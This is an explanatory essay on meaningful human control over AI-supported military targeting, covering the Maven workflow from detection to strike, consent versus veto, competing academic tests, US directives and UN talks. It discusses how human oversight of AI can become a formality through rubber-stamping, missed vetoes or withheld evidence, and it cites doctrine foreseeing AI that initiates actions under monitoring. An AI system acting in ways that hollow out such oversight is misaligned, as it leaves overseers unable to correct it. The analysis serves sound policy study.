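# Meaningful human control and confirmation in AI-supported military decision systems

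## What a confirmation step is and where it sits in a military decision

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person who decides on a use of force must have the information, time, understanding and power to make that decision themselves. The standard has become a practical matter because armed forces now use software to find, rank and propose targets, and more and more of it contains artificial intelligence. Such software, called a decision support system, gathers information and proposes or ranks options but formally leaves the decision to a person.

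A confirmation step is the point at which a named person must act before an AI-supported system may proceed. US officials answer worries about such systems by pointing to that person. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured senators in 2026 that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions, CNN's Sean Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Whether that assurance holds depends on the confirmation step.

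### One target, from sensor to strike

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is an unusually public example. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and Flecto's web page *Multi-Domain AI* reproduces the transcript and screens. A demonstration at a supplier's conference is good evidence of which buttons the system has, but it doesn't reliably show how long users think before pressing them.

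Suppose that a drone films a single vehicle.

1. Detection. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, scan the video. When a model finds a match, a yellow box appears around the vehicle on the user's screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes. The software decides here. People shaped the result earlier, when they chose the training images and the level of certainty at which the model reports a find.
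2. Identification. An analyst reviews the label and decides whether the box really holds a military vehicle. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward, which is meant as praise and is also a reason to ask how closely analysts look.
3. Nomination. A nomination is a proposed target that enters the approval process. The user opens a menu on the vehicle and picks "Nominate to board"; Stanley narrated the action as "left click, right click, left click". A person decides, and the vehicle becomes a card on a shared target board.
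4. Legal and collateral-damage review. Someone must establish that the vehicle is a lawful target and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The commander answers for that judgement and takes advice from judge advocates, the lawyers who serve in military commands. Software may supply part of the estimate.
5. Approval. The request goes up the chain of command, and an officer approves or refuses the strike. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises, describes the software's part as workflow support. It carries the request; the officer decides.
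6. Weapon assignment. An algorithm ranks the available weapons by factors such as time to target, distance and fuel, and the user can change how much each factor counts. In the demonstration the top match was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. The software ranks and a person selects.
7. Engagement. The user orders the strike from the same screen and a crew carries it out. People decide, unless the weapon they send is itself autonomous.
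8. Assessment. Sensors record the result and analysts examine the damage. The demonstration ended on a panel that rated "destroyed" and "no collateral damage" both above 95 per cent. Stanley did not say whether an analyst or a model had set those figures.

The first columns on Stanley's target board were for deliberate targets, which are planned in advance, and dynamic targets, which turn up during an operation. The next columns were for pairing with a weapon, execution, damage assessment and completion, in that order. No column name referred to legal review or approval, and Stanley did not say at which column an officer has to sign.

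In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), researchers at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condense several countries' published doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the attack. They add that in practice the phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once.

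Even in a simplified account of the process, people act at five points before a strike: they validate a label, nominate a target, approve the attack, select a weapon and give the order. An official who says that a human confirms every strike could mean any of these. Approval matters most because an officer with authority over the attack decides whether it should happen, but that decision depends on what passed the earlier stages.

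### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the Pentagon used nearly the same definition in the 2023 version of its directive and included weapons that an operator supervises. Maven, as its officials describe it, falls outside this definition. Frank Whitworth, who led the intelligence agency that ran the programme at the time, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

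Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety measures for decision support must therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

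Confirmation is a heavy task because the software has already done much of the deciding. An officer can approve or refuse only the targets the system presents. If a model fails to detect a missile launcher, the officer never gets to decide on it. If an algorithm ranks 50 candidates, the ones at the top get attention first. The officer's information about nearby civilians may come through the same system, so an error there can spoil even a careful judgement of proportionality. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such distortions can come from a design choice, without any technical fault or user error.

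Supporters reasonably reply that the old way also left little room for judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that reverses those shares could improve the human decision, depending on what commanders do with the time they save, but the published measures of Maven's success mostly cover speed and staffing. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one in the Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. She also reports that the Army hopes firing units will make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

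The hardware also does not always determine which of the two kinds a system is. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company has marketed it with an operator who supervises, while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. The drone could operate without that decision, so the requirement is a choice that people made and could change.

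### The loop, consent and veto, permission and mode

People usually describe these choices by saying that a human is in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it runs and nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates the first two with the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often speak as if it did.

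The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise because a targeting decision contains several loops. For example, an analyst may nominate a vehicle as a target, but the weapon may then determine when to fire without human involvement.

Consent and veto are more exact terms because they specify what happens when the person does nothing. Under consent, the action goes ahead only if a person approves it, while under veto it goes ahead unless a person objects in time. If an operator fails to respond because of overload, distraction or a failed radio link, the attack does not happen under consent but goes ahead under veto.

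In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without releasing the text. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but Pentagon planners foresee systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring seems to mean that a human could veto an action, but the passages Bloomberg quoted do not settle whether the human would have to approve before a weapon fired. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

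An approval must also specify what it covers. Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a single target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a lone tank that the swarm finds in the area.

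Permission is what the software allows a given operator to see, approve, change or stop at a given moment. Maven restricts data and adapts its interface according to the user's role or clearance, a feature that Probasco credits with helping NATO members join an exercise in 2023. These restrictions make sense for an alliance that handles secret information, but they also mean that two officers looking at the same vehicle can have different evidence and different controls.

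A mode is a setting that determines what effect an operator's action or inaction has. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Switching from manual to auto-fire removes the need for the operator's consent and leaves the operator with, at most, a veto. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in manual mode but engages in auto-fire mode.

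### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with the harm that weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 to give content to British ministers' promise that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided that its controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. In *Killer Robots*, the group's reply, Laura Boillot (2013) observed that a promise of "human control" rules out very little, because a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

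Boillot asked for three things in each individual attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information, including why a person or system suggested a specific object as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action, which amounts to consent in the sense above. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. That November, Article 36 put the idea to diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked them at what point human control ceases to be meaningful.

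The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly but lost some of its precision. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining it and noted that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear what the human was supposed to control. The paper also asked whether such control is equally necessary at every stage, from intelligence collection through the proportionality calculation to the decision to attack. That question is central to decision support because the software may do most of its work well before the final decision.

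For a decade, though, the diplomats discussed autonomous weapons and left decision support aside. Anna Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* explains that decision support did not seem to pose the same problem because, in theory, a human makes the decision. Reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Ukraine made it hard to accept that theory without examining it. Nadibaidze argues that a person's presence does not guarantee judgement, and that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate about what a system is doing. Blanchard and Bruun think governments could reasonably bring decision support into the existing talks, start a separate process or take no special approach at all, depending on what they are politically willing to do. Boillot's demand for the reasons behind a suggested target applies at least as well to decision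 support as to the weapons she was writing about.

The claim that a human approves every strike combines separate questions that each need their own evidence. The rules and the design of the workflow can show whether a person is involved, provided they identify which of the many clicks counts as approval. Establishing whether that person can judge the proposals requires measuring what operators see, how long they have and how often they catch a wrong one.

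To know whether the software leaves that person's powers unchanged, someone has to record every change to permissions, modes and rankings, and check that the operators were told. Stanley told the Palantir conference that Maven was the first system of his career to get better day after day, because the suppliers keep updating their tools. He meant this as praise, and the updates are useful for many purposes, but they also mean that the approval screen an officer trained on may not be the one in use on the day of the strike.

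## The standard to meet, in theory and in official rules

An officer who approves a target without looking at the evidence has formally confirmed the strike. Whether that officer exercised meaningful human control depends on the definition, and researchers have offered several since the NGO Article 36 coined the phrase. Governments use other terms in their rules, which mostly cover autonomous weapons and seldom cover software that proposes targets.

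A single case makes the definitions easier to compare. Software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, and an analyst nominates it as a target. An officer receives a card that gives the location, the label and a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer approves the strike without seeing the drone images or intelligence reports the card is based on. The card does not show whether the analyst studied those images for ten minutes or clicked past them in three seconds.

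### Three tests of one approval

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, derived their test from the ways in which soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons. It has three elements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their action is lawful.
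3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

A thought experiment illustrates what the test excludes. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon without knowing anything about the target or the consequences, so this human control is not meaningful.

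However, the person does not need complete information. A pilot who bombs a target planned in advance relies on the analysts, lawyers and commanders who chose it, and each of them is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre accept this division of labour but warn that relying on others does not mean "blind trust".

Whether the officer's approval of the attack on the missile launcher meets the standard therefore depends on what the analyst did. If the analyst studied the images and the officer knows what such a check involves, the approval can pass. The analyst then answers for the identification and the officer for the decision to attack. If the analyst merely clicked, the approval fails because both people only responded to a prompt. The card doesn't show which of these happened, so the officer needs another way to find out.

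Horowitz and Scharre were responding partly to a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 the committee asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. They argued that a definition almost no past weapon could meet does little to explain what is new about autonomy. This is convincing for weapons in flight but weaker for decision support, because a nomination can usually wait while the officer opens images the system already holds, unless the target is about to get away.

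The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, quotes the two conditions they drew from it:

- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Such reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
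- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one relevant person with a proper moral understanding of it.

Tracking depends on whether the nomination would disappear, or the card would at least carry a warning, if a family climbed into the vehicle. Tracing requires someone who understood what the strike would do and why that matters.

Neither condition mentions the person who approves. A system could pass even if that officer knew almost nothing, provided that analysts and software would withdraw the nomination when civilians appeared and that an analyst or commander understood the attack. A system in which news of the family never reaches the board would still fail, even if the officer studied every image. The test is therefore good for finding faults outside the approval screen but less useful for assessing the officer who uses it.

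If the analyst only clicked, the developers may be the only people with any understanding. They knew how the software behaves in general but nothing about this vehicle or who was standing near it. A judgement of proportionality depends on those facts, so it is hard to see how the developers' understanding could cover it.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, wrote their test specifically for decision support. They started from the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which concerns the machine's use of force, and changed its object. With decision support, they argue, the main danger is that the software's inferences distort a person's picture of the situation. Their "extended" control requires that human decision-makers be in a position to do four things:

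- check whether what the software reports about the world is true;
- form a considered, well-informed judgement of its recommendations;
- estimate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter the software's information and advice.

The words "in a position to" matter here. An officer who could open the images with one click and had ten minutes to study them was in that position, but neglected to use it. An officer whose account could not open the images, or who had 40 cards to clear before the end of the hour, was not in that position.

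Amoroso and colleagues give three technical reasons why users must be able to check a model's output. A model's accuracy across thousands of test images does not show whether a particular output is right. Image models can make mistakes that no human observer would make. Their processing is also often too opaque for a user to learn why they reached an answer.

Checking, though, uses up some of the time that fast software was meant to save. Nuclear early warning is an extreme example, because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch and verifying an AI alert could use up the minutes the AI saved. In ordinary targeting, commanders often create the time shortage themselves by pressing staff to keep pace with the software.

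Applied to three versions of the missile-launcher case, the tests give different verdicts:

| What happened before the approval | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Extended control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst studied the images, but the officer's account cannot open them | Met, if the officer knows what the analyst checked | Met, if the nomination would change with the facts | Not met for the officer |
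| Nobody studied the images, although the officer had access and time | Not met | Doubtful, because only the developers understood anything relevant | Met by the system, which the officer failed to use |
| Nobody studied the images, and the officer had no time to do so | Not met | Doubtful, for the same reason | Not met |

All the verdicts in the table assume that the military has tested the system and trained its users. The "not met" verdict in the top row may be too strict, because "human decision-makers" could include the analyst, and Amoroso and colleagues want commanders to divide responsibilities clearly along the chain of command. The choice of test still has practical consequences. A military that withholds secret images from approving officers can meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard by documenting the analyst's work, but it will struggle to meet the extended standard. If it instead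 gives every officer access to every image, it can meet the extended standard on paper even if nobody looks at the images. To pass all three tests, a military would have to give officers access and time, and record that someone examined the evidence.

### Does control achieve what its supporters want?

In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, Eggert (2024) asks what purpose the standard serves. She thinks it solves less than its supporters hope, though she does not want to abandon it. Her chapter concerns autonomous weapons and takes control to mean direct control in real time, so her objections apply only partly to decision support.

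Eggert responds to the common argument that human control keeps attacks within the laws of war by pointing out that those laws permit some killings that are morally wrong. An army that fights for an unjust cause may lawfully kill civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target. A human with perfect control could approve that attack while complying with every rule. Eggert adds that if people had to enforce stricter moral principles at each engagement, the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

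That last point is a difficulty for an autonomous weapon, but decision-support systems are designed to have a human decide at each engagement. An approval screen still cannot close the gap between law and morality, because an officer who carefully checks a target in an unjust war is still fighting an unjust war. But this shows only that control is insufficient, and few people who want officers to see the evidence claim otherwise. Wood, who disagrees with many campaigners about what control requires, also thinks control has value, if only as a minimum condition for using such systems.

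Eggert's second objection concerns dignity. Human Rights Watch has argued that machines cannot comprehend the value of a life and so should not decide to end one. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus doubts that this distinguishes machines from soldiers. He argues that soldiers in battle target enemies because they are enemies, and seldom have the chance to reflect on the value of each life. Eggert answers that humans are at least capable of this reflection, but she also holds that human control does not guarantee that dignity will be respected.

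The main question for decision support is whether having that capacity is enough. The officer who approved the missile launcher as a target could have thought about the people inside it, but did not see them. That approval respects dignity if dignity requires only that a being capable of moral understanding make the decision. But if someone must actually consider the people who will die, the approval fails just as a machine's decision would.

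Eggert argues that control over an autonomous weapon mainly makes people responsible for failing to step in and prevent harm. This describes a veto well. When the officer must consent, the attack happens because the officer approved it, which is a more direct ground for blame. The risk is that the military then blames an officer who had no way to discover the mistake.

Courts and investigators have faced similar problems without any AI. Another chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, which also contains Eggert's, cites the 2006 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on the commander Naser Orić. The tribunal treated the power to sign orders as a sign of effective control, provided that the signature was not purely formal and did not merely carry out a decision that others had made. The judges were concerned with a commander's power over subordinates, but the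 same reasoning suits an approval screen, where logged signatures are weak evidence of control if the people signing lacked the means to make a real decision.

The same chapter discusses NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor found that certain civilian objects were misidentified because databases were inadequate and people wrongly assumed the data in them were accurate. In that instance at least, some of the consequences fell on an agency that supplied information, when the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

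Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) offers an answer to Eggert's question about purpose. It gives humans three roles: to act as a fail-safe, to ensure that someone is accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. These correspond closely to compliance, responsibility and dignity. The paper also rejects a single level of control for all weapons and uses. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's later paper with Mauri, the fail-safe role matters most for decision support, because a person who cannot detect the software's failures provides only a façade of control.

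The fail-safe role is also the easiest to test. An experimenter can give officers 100 nominations, ten of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject, whereas no experiment can settle whether an approval respected the dignity of the person killed. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) identify Eggert's three problems in health care, finance, vehicles and aviation too, so experience with human checks in those fields is relevant here.

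### Must a person watch while it happens?

Wood accepts that humans should meaningfully control their weapons, but disputes that they have to do so in real time. He argues that they can exercise that control in advance by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or release it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are moving and farmers are asleep. Nobody watches the weapon in flight, yet it attacks roughly what the commander intended. Wood calls a system used this way "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading".

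He also rejects tracking as a requirement. A thermostat cannot respond to moral reasons, but its owner still controls it. If the office is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the owner has used that control badly but still has it. He adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to follow moral reasons. The thermostat example does not defeat tracking if the requirement applies to people and equipment together, because an owner who remembers the colleague and turns up the heating makes the combined system respond to the colleague's condition.

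Seumas Miller (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about unsupervised weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues that states should prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but that some human-supervised weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions. Eggert makes the related point that human control before a weapon is activated hardly proves that control is unnecessary afterwards. The tanks that scattered while a drone swarm was on its way illustrate the worry, because the reliability of limits set in advance depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to set them.

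Wood explicitly assumes that the people who deploy the system act in good faith and know its limits, and that the system does not learn during use. Some decision support would fail these conditions even though a human approves each target. The officer with the missile-launcher card may not know that the model confuses launchers with lorries, did not choose the confidence threshold, and may be using a version that the supplier updated last week. On Wood's terms, a commander who releases an unwatched anti-tank weapon over an empty field at night could have more control than this officer.

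### What the Pentagon's weapons directive covers

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise this judgment when deciding to deploy a weapon, without approving each shot.

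The directive gives the phrase content through requirements for design, testing and training. Horowitz and Scharre list those of the 2012 version:

- safety mechanisms in hardware and software;
- realistic tests against opponents who adapt;
- limits on how long the system operates;
- protection against tampering and cyberattack;
- training for operators and doctrine for using the weapon.

The 2023 version of the directive, as Wood quotes it, requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the weapon's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for some types, including certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises.

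The directive applies to weapons, both autonomous and semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, but they may find potential targets, point them out and rank them, so targeting software built into a weapon falls under the directive. A separate system such as Maven largely does not, because it sends a proposed target to a person, who then orders a crew to attack with a separate weapon.

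If the software that labelled the missile launcher were part of an air-defence battery, the directive would require its makers to show that trained operators could understand it and see its status. Oddly, the directive does not require this when a similar model puts a card on a target board, although the officer relies on the model just as heavily. The laws of war, including the commander's duty to take precautions, still apply to the attack, but they bind the people who attack and do not specify what a screen must display.

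Just Security argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, had already given the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. Anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check it against the version the memorandum required.

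The memorandum requires the update to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and without undercutting commanders' authority, and to fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires all AI adopted by the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and says suppliers must not be able to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. It also makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. The phrase "human oversight" appears once in the memorandum, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

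The White House defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action ...". This definition is broader in scope than the weapons directive because it applies to all AI in the national security agencies, including decision support. But it is much weaker than the academic tests, because it does not specify who monitors, whether that person must understand the output, or whether the correction must come before the harm.

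If the missile launcher turns out to have been a fuel lorry, a technician might read the damage report and raise the model's confidence threshold the next morning. The system would then arguably meet the definition, because someone has monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, even though the officer never saw the evidence. A stricter reader could take "as needed" to mean in time to prevent the harm, but the memorandum does not settle this.

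Rules for decision support could also come from other parts of the memorandum. It ordered a general policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, as well as a classified annex. For an officer at a target board, the general policy may matter more than the weapons directive. The memorandum also ordered, within 120 days, a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI. It cancelled the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and the guidance attached to it.

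### The targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the American services decide what to attack, so it applies to target nominations and approvals more directly than the weapons directive does. The April 2026 revision is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contains the forecast, already mentioned, that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor them. It goes further by saying that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to striking it. But the doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without providing them.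 The revision also added material on reducing civilian harm.

The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conditions. A Pentagon official was firmer, saying that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the day Bloomberg published its report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting, and Cameron Stanley promised a network of AI agents that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

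The official's answer is consistent with the doctrine, because it describes present practice and the passages that worry critics describe what may come. But the answer does not resolve the case of the missile launcher. A commander who approves a nomination without seeing it is in charge of the decision in the official's sense, and because two people clicked, the software has not selected a target "autonomously".

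### The UN talks, the Red Cross and NATO

Diplomats have moved away from "meaningful human control", the phrase that Article 36 gave them. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in its 2025 negotiating text. Wood thinks some states had come to see the older phrase as too politicised, but he finds much of the same idea in the new wording. Under the draft, an autonomous weapon's effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use, and its operators must work under a responsible chain of command.

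The demand for traceable and explainable effects would help the officer with the missile launcher, but it does not apply because the group's subject is autonomous weapons and in this case a person selects the target. Amoroso and colleagues want governments to go further and adopt a treaty on military AI that covers decision support. Because relations between the major powers are poor, they suggest writing the extended standard into national doctrine and military manuals as a second-best option.

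Human Rights Watch has long asked for more than the draft text. In 2016 it told diplomats that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. Wood objects that such a rule would also outlaw anti-missile defences that react faster than a person can. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind in 2015. Wood adds that the legal term "attack" can cover a larger operation as well as a single strike. The campaigners' demand is less radical for decision support, since officers already approve targets one by one, but it is difficult to ensure that each approval is meaningful.

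The Red Cross avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and sets practical conditions. Under its 2021 position, as Amoroso and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to assess whether a weapon's design or the situation confines it to legitimate military targets. The position also calls for limits on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation, and for supervision that allows people to intervene or switch it off in time.

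These documents set conditions for weapons but give little guidance on what an approving officer's screen should look like. Amoroso and colleagues draw that guidance from human factors research, including a 2025 technical report from NATO's science and technology organisation. They recommend that designers slow the process down at high-stakes decisions, flag situations in which users are likely to rely too much on the software, and present results in a form that people can interpret, without too much detail. They also recommend training users to be sceptical of the software, since an operator can know how to use it without knowing when the model tends to fail.

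### What each standard asks of an operator

- Horowitz and Scharre: know what colleagues have checked, judge whether the attack is lawful, and use a tested system after proper training.
- Tracking and tracing: report a relevant change, such as the arrival of civilians, and have the nomination change with it, while at least one person understands what the strike will do.
- Extended control: open the evidence, check it, estimate the effects of the strike, and reject the recommendation.
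- Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 wording: understand the weapon, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.
- NSPM-11: monitor the system and its results, and correct it.
- The UN group's 2025 draft: predict and explain the weapon's effects, and act within a responsible chain of command.
- Human Rights Watch: control each individual attack.
- The Red Cross: assess whether the weapon will attack only legitimate military targets, and intervene or deactivate it in time.

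## Designing the step at which a person confirms

Rules that call for human judgement leave most of the approval screen's design to the people who build it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical AI targeting programme through the software acquisition pathway, a Pentagon procedure for buying software. The programme manager must obey the department's policies on responsible AI, but the procedure has no fixed check, before the execution phase begins, that human oversight is technically possible. Designers therefore make seemingly routine interface choices, such as how long a request stays open and whether the images load with it, that largely determine whether an officer who approves a strike exercises any judgement.

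### Consent or veto

The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation. Applied to a strike, they look like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Staff find and choose the target themselves |
| 2 | Offers every option | Software lists all the vehicles it detected |
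| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shortlists five vehicles |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends one vehicle, and people carry out any strike |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The officer's approval releases the weapon |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The weapon fires after 30 seconds of silence |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The officer learns of the strike afterwards |
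| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | The officer has to enquire |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it selects that option | The officer may never learn of the strike |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Nobody can intervene |

Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. At level 4, as at level 5, nothing happens without a person, but someone must also carry out the strike as a separate act. Maven, as its officials demonstrated it, is closer to level 4, because a crew still has to execute the order. This separate step gives another person a chance to notice a mistake.

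Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether a system's level on the scale predicts how well people will perform, and whether the scale is useful for designing highly automated systems. Shneiderman (2020) separates automation from human control and argues that a system can have a lot of both. For example, software that fetches every recent image of a vehicle and shows them to the officer increases both automation and the officer's control. Despite these criticisms, a designer still has to choose between levels 5 and 6.

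A veto suits defence against attacks that leave no time for consent, such as a missile seconds away from a ship. It also spares people from approving hundreds of routine actions. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports a test of it in a simulation where each participant supervised four drones that attacked air defences. The 12 participants were students and military personnel, and three worked at each of automation levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. At level 6, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within a window of up to 30 seconds. At the other levels, the participants gave those commands themselves.

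From time to time a message cancelled a target, and participants who missed or forgot the message destroyed something they should have left alone. This happened eight times, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. The veto group and the group with the least software support made more of these errors than the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant, as expected with three people in each group. The veto group also understood the current situation better when the experimenters asked about it, apparently because it had less to do, but its members still let wrong strikes through.

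Cummings and Mitchell concluded that veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, though it could work for reconnaissance. Their advice is sensible, but it rests more on the harm a wrong strike would do than on their data. They also left out level 5, so their experiment does not directly compare the two forms of confirmation.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found strong support for consent, mostly because it kept the pilot in control. The pilots' preference shifted towards veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. That shift is understandable in a cockpit but worrying for targeting, because a veto depends on the officer objecting in time, and an overloaded officer is the least likely to do so.

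A person with a veto must also decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed air traffic system in which controllers would handle only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave too little time to act.

Consent also has a weakness, which is that people can start approving outputs as a matter of routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every output provides no oversight when this happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls case-by-case approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends approval for high-stakes cases and monitoring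 for the rest. Most nominations can wait, so consent is the better default for them, but the military then has to keep the number of approvals within what people can examine.

### What one approval covers

An approval can cover a single target, a batch of targets, or anything of a certain kind within an area and a period. Approving one target at a time ties the decision to specific evidence. Approving a batch saves time and adds little risk if the targets are alike, such as the hardened shelters on one military airfield. If the batch is the day's top 50 nominations, the person approving it can easily miss a misidentified lorry at number 37.

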